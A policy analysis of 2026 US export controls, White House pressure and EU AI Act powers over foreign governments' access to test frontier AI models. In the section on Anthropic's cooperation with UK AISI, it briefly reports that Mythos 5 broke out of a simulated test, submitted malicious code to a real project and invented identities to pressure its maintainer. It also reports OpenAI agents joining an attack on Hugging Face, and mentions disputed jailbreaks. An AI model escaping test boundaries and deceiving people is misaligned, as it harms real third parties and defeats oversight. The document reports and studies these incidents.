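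The order restricted access, which is the hardest to bring under the law. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought the bureau lacked that authority. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has.

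Rozenshtein suggests that the government might have justified a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, if some answers are controlled technology and the safeguards cannot reliably stop the model from giving them. The legality of the order would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, put the government's case more broadly in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability it exists to govern.

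Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A ruling might have settled the matter, but Commerce withdrew the requirement while Legion was still seeking one. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The advisory opinions and the June letter therefore still conflict, and companies and foreign institutes have no clear answer on whether remote testing is an export.

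### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration had taken a more conventional approach in its last week in office, when it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). The rule extended export controls to the weights of advanced models and sorted countries into tiers, so a government could find out how the rule treated it.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, though accounts of its end differ. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it as soon as he returned to office, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, no control on weights was in effect when Anthropic released Fable 5.

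The rule would have done little to stop the kind of testing UK AISI does, which leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown reads the rule as covering weights but not models, and the rule did not treat using a hosted model as an export. The June letter applied to only one company, but it went further than the rule by requiring a licence to use a model, which is the restriction that matters most to foreign overseers.

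### Who lost access, and who may have

Fable 5's customers, including Americans, were by far the largest group to lose access. Anthropic described it as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It had been on sale for three days, so that figure presumably includes everyone who could have used it.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost the right to use the two models. An exemption on 26 June restored that right only for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned at the time that even a control limited to weights could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

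Fewer organisations probably lost access to Mythos 5 than press reports suggest, though Anthropic has not said how many. The reports say about 150 organisations in fifteen or more countries were using it, but that figure probably refers to users of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) says that Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, and places this next to the June release. But it also says that Project Glasswing had grown from 20 organisations to 150 while its partners were using Mythos Preview, an April model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Anthropic says that only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5.

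National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that some partners, including Cisco and Dragos, confirmed they still had the older model, Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention by name. Cisco and Dragos are American companies, so their access does not show what happened to foreign partners.

No public source shows whether foreign government testers lost access. On 16 June, a British minister told the House of Lords about UK AISI's pre-launch tests and said that both models were now unavailable worldwide. No peer asked directly whether the institute still had access, and the minister did not say.

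Circumstantial evidence suggests that UK AISI did not keep its access. Its staff in London are foreign persons under the order, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to keep serving them. The White House reportedly refused Britain an exemption, and the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. However, the matter was handled through private letters, and Commerce could have licensed a few British testers without announcing it.

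If the institute did lose access, the damage was limited, because it had finished its tests before the launch and kept the results. But it could not have tested the new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, tested both these and the old ones during the dispute, and mentions no foreign government doing so. British users who returned to Fable 5 on 1 July may therefore have been relying on a classifier that only the American government had checked.

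The settlement also strengthened the host state's oversight. Anthropic promised its American government partners expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, dedicated staff to work with the evaluators, and computing power for government testing. It made no comparable promise to any foreign government in the same announcement.

### Whether the danger justified the order

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick gave the legal basis for the order but not the facts behind it. Commerce said it was acting under its powers over technology that might reach a foreign military or intelligence agency, according to an article on the website of Rep. Liccardo's office that draws on a copy of the letter. The article adds that the government had offered no official explanation. Anthropic complained that officials had given it their evidence only verbally.

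David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this account, the order was a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

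Anthropic's account is very different. On 12 June it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. By 30 June it had tested the claim more thoroughly and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese intelligence agency did not need Fable 5 for anything in the Amazon report.

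Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The tests also cover only the Amazon technique. UK AISI's jailbreak looks more worrying, because it produced malicious answers and sometimes worked through several steps of an attack. Some of the best public evidence for the government's concern came from a foreign institute whose staff fell under the ban. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether UK AISI's finding had influenced the order.

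Kessler testified that no phone call had prompted the letter and that the government had evaluated the risk itself, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may still have thought the remaining risk too high, but it published no assessment that would let outsiders tell. An independent tester with access to the model would have been valuable in those two weeks, but the order made it illegal for Anthropic to give foreign testers access without a licence.

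Many critics accepted that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release but objected to how Commerce had acted. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Center for Data Innovation pointed out that the settlement left no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. It also warned that companies may cooperate less and disclose fewer weaknesses if those that do so face recalls.

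That warning applies to foreign testers as well. A developer that lets UK AISI test its model and publish a jailbreak might now face an export order from Washington. That risk would give the developer a reason to restrict testing or delay publication, even if no official asked it to.

The R Street Institute makes the opposite kind of criticism, that export controls suit software badly because they work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is persuasive for weights that have leaked or that a developer has published, but not for a model that runs only on servers the developer controls or rents. Smugglers can move chips through third countries for years, but they can't do the same with a hosted model because its customers never receive the weights. Commerce sent one letter on a Friday evening, and within hours nobody outside the company and its government partners could use Fable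 5.

### Whether the order was an aberration

Some evidence suggests the order was a one-off, in which case foreign governments can learn little from it about how the United States will treat them. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict military use of its models. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Commerce also lifted the order quickly once Anthropic had improved its classifier. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, which suggests there was no settled plan to keep foreigners out.

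Even if the order came from a personal or political quarrel, foreign access would still have a poor foundation. UK AISI cannot influence relations between the White House and Anthropic, and a breakdown in them would end its access as completely as a deliberate policy would. If the order was an aberration, future orders seem less likely but are also harder to predict.

The administration's interest appears to have gone beyond one company. On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order, OpenAI announced the restricted first release of GPT-5.6 that Washington had requested, and said it had told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step. No export order required the restriction, and an executive order of 2 June had described cooperation with the government before release as voluntary. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such cooperation can be when a developer knows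 that refusing might lead to an export control. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler encouraged that doubt by saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

The January 2025 rule is also evidence, because it came from the Biden administration, which disagreed with the Trump administration about most of AI policy. Both decided that the government should have a say in which foreigners receive the most capable American models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as a step towards a system in which different countries get different versions of the same model. Commerce has not announced such a policy, and it withdrew the only order that resembled one.

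A second order would probably harm the United States less. The June shutdown hit American users and companies, and Rozenshtein thought that a long ban could damage confidence in the whole US industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. HSF Kramer reports that during the dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to reliably tell foreigners from Americans, a future order could spare American customers. Foreign users and testers would then lose the protection they had in June, when the government could not cut them off without cutting off Americans too. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told its parliament in July that export controls would keep shaping access and that it would diversify its suppliers.

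This use of the legal instrument may well turn out to be a one-off, because its authority over hosted models is doubtful and the administration found with OpenAI that a request could be enough. But the administration's wish to decide which foreigners receive a frontier model had appeared before June and continued afterwards. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

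## The White House request to withhold new models from Britain's testers

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The June export order had affected every user of two models, and how it affected foreign testers is still unknown. The September request targeted Britain's testers specifically, so it fits the argument that foreign governments lose oversight access once the host state treats AI as a security matter better than any earlier event does. But on 12 October a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models again.

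### What the executive order set up

In the summer before the request, the US government arranged to see new models before anyone else. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how capable models are at cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director at the White House and other officials.

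The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

Because the tests are secret, a developer has to ask whether its next model will be covered. A foreign institute is in a worse position, because the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but contains nothing about allied governments, and the State Department is not among the agencies it names. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners.

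Whether a foreign testing institute can also be a trusted partner matters a great deal to UK AISI. Suppose a developer finishes a model on day 0, gives it to trusted partners on day 30 and releases it to the public on day 44. American agencies could have the model to themselves for the first 30 days. UK AISI would have 14 days to test before the public release if it counts as a partner, and may have none if it doesn't. The order does not forbid the developer from giving British testers access on day 0, alongside the Americans, so the result depends on what the framework contains or what officials ask for.

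At first the order looked mild. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House postponed the signing planned for 21 May at the last minute after tech executives objected. A leaked draft had given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI to test their models before release.

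That fairly describes what developers had to do, but the order also changed who did the testing. UK AISI had a working relationship with CAISI, and the two published joint work in July. Under the order, the NSA makes the main decision, and CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only one of the offices consulted. By late August, one headline read *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

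### Why a voluntary framework may work as a licence

The administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Only the participating companies know the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. But in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, was asked before Congress whether the administration would establish public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he answered, "I think that's going to happen", according to MLex.

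The framework is not formally a licence, since the executive order provides that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But after the June letter to Anthropic, developers had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), an article for companies' legal departments, describes the framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

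The release of GPT-5.6 shows how such a system can work without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request to limit the release came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad release. The Center for American Progress regards this sequence as de facto government approval.

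Later that month, the administration reportedly extended its control to the choice of partners. Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their restricted models, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people and relayed in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House disputed this, and an official said that participation is voluntary and that no release needs the government's approval.

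The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes Trump, bases much of its case on his record of retaliation. Ropes & Gray, a corporate law firm that does not share that opposition, describes the mechanism in similar terms. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" while pointing to the secret benchmarks and the review window managed by the government. It is unclear how much coercion developers needed. Anthropic had itself called for mandatory testing, and both it and OpenAI had let American officials test their models for years, so they might have agreed to most of the framework without any threat. They had much less reason to want their own launches delayed, so the GPT-5.6 case is better evidence of pressure than the companies' participation.

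A real licensing law would probably serve foreign governments better. They could read it, see whether it exempted allied testers, and lobby for an exemption if it didn't. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists as unknown in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents sharing models with foreign governments. The companies that could answer depend on the administration's goodwill. If a developer turns UK AISI away, it may be following a clause in the framework, complying with a request made by phone, or making its own commercial choice, and the institute can't tell which unless someone explains.

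Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. UK AISI can therefore test the best Chinese open models without permission from Washington, but it needs permission to test the closed American models, which were the most capable available.

### From Mythos 5.1 to the October reversal

Until September, Britain had unusually good access to Anthropic's models. When the company announced Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and the institute published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June, the institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch.

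Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials suspected a wider "protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. It also reported that prominent organisations on the American left and right had jointly asked the administration to publish its framework.

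Parliament was having trouble getting information from the institute at the same time. On 7 September, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1, but de Zoete addressed it in a letter to him that month, which Kelly quotes. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear on release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute was speaking daily with its industry partners and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

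According to Mint's account of the Politico report, the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. "They're American companies", the official said, and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

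A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. The British government played down the effect and said it was working closely with Washington.

The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, who was at the United Nations that week to argue for a "single set of global principles and standards" on AI, with the institute in a leading role. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Also that week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Mint suggests that such incidents may explain why Washington wanted to examine models before foreign governments received them. Because the files were Australian, such incidents are also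 an obvious reason for foreign governments to want their own tests.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a London speech that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models". NDTV Profit, which carries Bloomberg's report, describes this as the reversal of a US policy that had required White House approval first. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's report that Washington changed its mind after Narayan lobbied it. Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. He published no agreement, and these reports quote no American official on what Washington had promised.

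### How much access Britain lost

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is publicly known to have been unable to access. Kelly counted the launch of Opus 5.5 as a second refusal by Anthropic, but he relied on the reported request and added "if confirmed". The Indian Express points out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. De Zoete told Byrne that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The institute had access to Astra, OpenAI's flagship, so it had not lost all access to frontier models.

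Even for Mythos 5.1, nobody has shown that the White House request caused Anthropic to withhold the model. LBC states that it did, while Mint writes that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations, and according to Bloomberg it gave UK AISI no explanation. None of these reports dates the request, so it may have come before or after the launch.

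The June dispute offers another possible cause. When Commerce let Mythos 5 return, it went first to trusted partners in the United States, and The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. Anthropic may have applied the same restriction to the next version. In that case, the export order would still have been limiting foreign testing two months after Commerce withdrew it, without anyone needing to decide to extend those limits.

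The American official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with Astra, unless US agencies reviewed Astra first and then let OpenAI share it. If so, the policy was to give British testers access after American ones, and the institute had less time with Astra but still received it. Bloomberg, however, reported the request as a change of policy. Neither government has published the dates on which its testers received each model, which would settle the question.

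The only model Narayan named in the announcement of 12 October was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example also left open whether either company had resumed sharing. Better evidence that OpenAI had done so came in December, when the institute published its results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

The evidence for Anthropic is more mixed. On 23 October the company and UK AISI published work on an incident from July, described by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 had failed to retrieve protected information in a test that was supposed to take place on a simulated network. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. UK AISI found that the model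 kept trying such attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people, and that its internal reasoning often treated them as simulated. Because these findings cover the model's reasoning as well as its behaviour, they suggest that Anthropic was still cooperating closely with the institute in October.

But the work was on Mythos 5. Narayan did not say whether his testers had received Mythos 5.1, and it remains unclear whether Anthropic ever shared it. The institute couldn't assume that Mythos 5.1 would behave like Mythos 5, because models can differ widely. When Anthropic replayed the July test from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models in similar conditions.

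### The British institute and its American counterpart

The main reason to think that Washington gains from British testing is that UK AISI has much more funding than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's funding at roughly $80 million a year and CAISI's at $10 million. The often-quoted figure of £360 million, which appears in The Star, is the British government's total backing over several years.

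CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Its director was dismissed in April within days of his appointment, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director. In May the centre judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it rated another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing.

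In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The officials spoke anonymously and the arrangement is informal, so its practical effect is uncertain, but it fits other changes that autumn. Trump had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties organisation, sees Clayton's appointment as part of a push to treat model safety as a security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

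This is both bad news and an opportunity for UK AISI. Its American partner had been a technical body that published its results and sat in the Commerce Department. If that partner answers to the White House, British testers' requests to share a model or a finding may go through the same circle of officials who asked developers to withhold models from them. But every evaluation that CAISSI doesn't publish makes the British ones more useful to companies, Congress and other governments. The administration may disagree, since it kept its own framework secret.

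The comparison of budgets also overstates how much Washington needs the help. The NSA runs the classified benchmark, so CAISSI's $10 million is only part of what America spends on testing. That benchmark covers cyber operations, where the United States can draw on the NSA and may feel little need for British advice. Britain probably has more to offer on other risks. CyberScoop describes earlier work on chemical and biological dangers as well as hacking, for which developers gave the American and British institutes access to models, classifiers and training data. If the NSA concentrates on cyber capability and CAISSI stays small, few public bodies with real access will be left to study the other risks.

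### A favour, or a delay between allies

On the more pessimistic reading, UK AISI lost access to a model because officials asked a company to withhold it, and regained access because a minister asked for it. Neither step involved a statute. The White House gave no public notice, and the institute had no decision to appeal. Narayan came close to accepting this description. When journalists pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that testing would continue, "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". Those conversations are the only guarantee he mentioned. They would be an especially weak guarantee if the two governments quarrelled over global AI rules, which Burnham had promised to make the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency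 and which Trump had said he would resist.

The other reading gives more weight to how quickly the problem ended. A host government has sensible reasons to examine a dangerous model first. It needs time to fix its own networks, and each additional organisation that holds a version without safeguards increases the risk of misuse or theft. UK AISI went 41 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement, kept its access to Astra, and published detailed work on American models before the end of the year. On this reading, two allies disagreed about who should test first and settled it through normal diplomacy, and the interruption was trivial compared with the eleven and a half years that Britain waited for American atomic information.

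The timing of Mythos 5.1 counts against a simple security review as the reason for the delay. Under the executive order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. American partners already had Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so a review on that schedule should have ended by then. Yet on 24 September the White House was still defending a policy of making allies wait. The official's second aim, securing American systems, might explain the longer wait, because the order sets no time limit for that work. In that case, the allies' wait has no fixed end, and Americans have access to the model's capabilities throughout it.

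Nobody disputes that Britain had no right to the models, so the pessimistic reading is correct about the legal position. The two readings differ over how Washington will use its freedom next time. One kind of evidence is how long British testers wait for each new model. A short, consistent wait, whatever the state of relations between the two governments, would make a security review the better explanation, while a wait that grows during political disputes and shrinks after summits would show that Washington treats access as a favour.

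How Washington treats other allies would also help show its motive. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have their own testing institutes, and a review meant to protect American networks would give no reason to keep a model from Canada or Japan once it was safe to share with Britain. Bloomberg described what Narayan had won as "preferential access". If that access stays exclusive to Britain, it would suggest that Washington was rewarding a particular government and not just completing a security check.

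Publishing the framework would show whether it gives allied testers a role, though an informal request could still override it. A harder test would come if UK AISI published a finding that embarrassed the White House and then asked for the next model. The British government could provide some evidence now by disclosing when the institute received each model since April, and whether it ever received Mythos 5.1, without revealing anything about how the models work.

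## The European Union's legal right to inspect models

Britain lost and regained access to American models in 2026 without any change in the law. The European Union's access is based on the AI Act, so a developer that refused its inspectors would be breaking European law. Once the United States treats frontier models as a security matter, the EU's continued access would depend on which models the Act covers and whether developers obey American or European authorities when their demands conflict.

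### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission normally starts an inquiry by requesting documents. Under Article 91, in the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, it may request the records that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the developer "shall supply the information requested". The information must be relevant to compliance with the Act, so the Commission cannot use this power to ask about a model that the Act doesn't cover.

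If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for a large-scale danger, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

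The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows it to request access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. The developer must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This presumably includes safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous tasks. UK AISI's published agreement with Google DeepMind contains no commitments this specific.

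Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine developers that ignore a request for information, answer it misleadingly or obstruct an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

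Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but none of these articles gives the Commission a fixed period of access to a model before release. It may therefore learn of a model early without being able to test it.

### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.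 The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for some AI systems, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered. Article 91, which governs models, contains no such exception, so the better reading is that the developers had to reply. They did reply, so nobody had to test whether the requests were binding.

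On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026), citing the German outlet Heise, reported that the Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. In one, more than 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still did not know how many there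 had been or which had occurred in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She said an investigation was a possible next step.

In its first three months of enforcement, the AI Office publicly used only the mildest of its powers. Meanwhile, UK AISI, which has no legal powers, published work with Anthropic on one model's internal reasoning during a similar incident. Experience and staffing explain part of the difference. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only about 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before August.

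In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Act is also limited because developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these were choices. This objection is strongest while the AI Office relies on questionnaires. If the Office ran its own evaluation, it could set its own standard for passing.

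### Five months of asking for Mythos

The EU spent the spring and summer of 2026 asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, which UK AISI had received in April. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, offered access to its own model in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led its discussions with the Commission. The week before, Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

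Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to press their case. Anthropic then proposed giving ENISA access, but The Next Web quoted an agency spokesperson as saying that "the conditions are still being agreed". One of those conditions was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

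Anthropic also told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, so European officials had to take up the matter with Washington. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* cites CNBC for this and apparently predates the export order of 12 June. If so, Anthropic felt bound by its government's wishes before any public order required it to follow them.

ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says that the June order had complicated the talks. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by then, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also withheld from UK AISI.

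Britain had no legal right to inspect models, yet it tested Mythos some five months before the EU did. Critics of statutory access can cite this, but the comparison is unfair for most of that period because the Commission could not compel access until 2 August, the date Virkkunen had given Parliament for when access would "become mandatory". The Commission did have its powers in September, but Regnier still credited ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention Article 92. Neither the EU, with its statute in force, nor Britain, with its voluntary agreement, got access to Mythos 5.1.

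### Models outside the Act

The Commission may have had no legal right to inspect Mythos 5.1. According to the Commission's guidance, the AI Act's rules on models bind companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. Anthropic said it had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If so, it had not placed the model on the EU market and had no obligations to the AI Office for it. A host state can therefore end the EU's right to inspect a model just by confining it to domestic customers.

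The Commission also has little power to inspect models that a developer uses only internally. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if it does not affect people's rights. A developer might spend six months using an unreleased model to write code and design its successor. The AI Office could argue that such a model is essential to the resulting products, but it would have to win that argument before it could inspect the model.

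The Act also exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt whether the Act covers the July attack, which began during an internal OpenAI evaluation. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. Under that reading, the Commission could examine an internal model only after an accident.

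The Act's exclusion for military work is limited to AI systems. It does not mention general-purpose AI models, which the Act regulates separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is a working product that contains it, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems insofar as they are placed on the market, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a private contractor can benefit from it.

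Read literally, the Act requires a developer that sells a model in Europe to let the AI Office inspect it, even if an army has built a targeting tool on top of it. The word "exclusively" supports this reading, since a model with paying civilian customers is not exclusively military. A developer could argue that legislators meant to keep all defence work out of the Act and overlooked models. The recital explaining the exclusion, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, does little to support that argument. It also refers to systems, and it justifies the exclusion by the defence policies of the EU and its member states, not those of the United States. The limits of the exclusion are still uncertain. An analysis in Verfassungsblog suggests that a future ruling could bring it into line with earlier EU case law, and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice.

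The wording matters more for a model with both commercial and military customers than for one built solely for the Pentagon, which would never reach the European market. If a developer sold a model in Paris and supplied a modified version to the US military, the AI Office could demand the weights of the commercial version, which would reveal a good deal about the military one. The US government would then have a security reason to object to the inspection of a commercial product.

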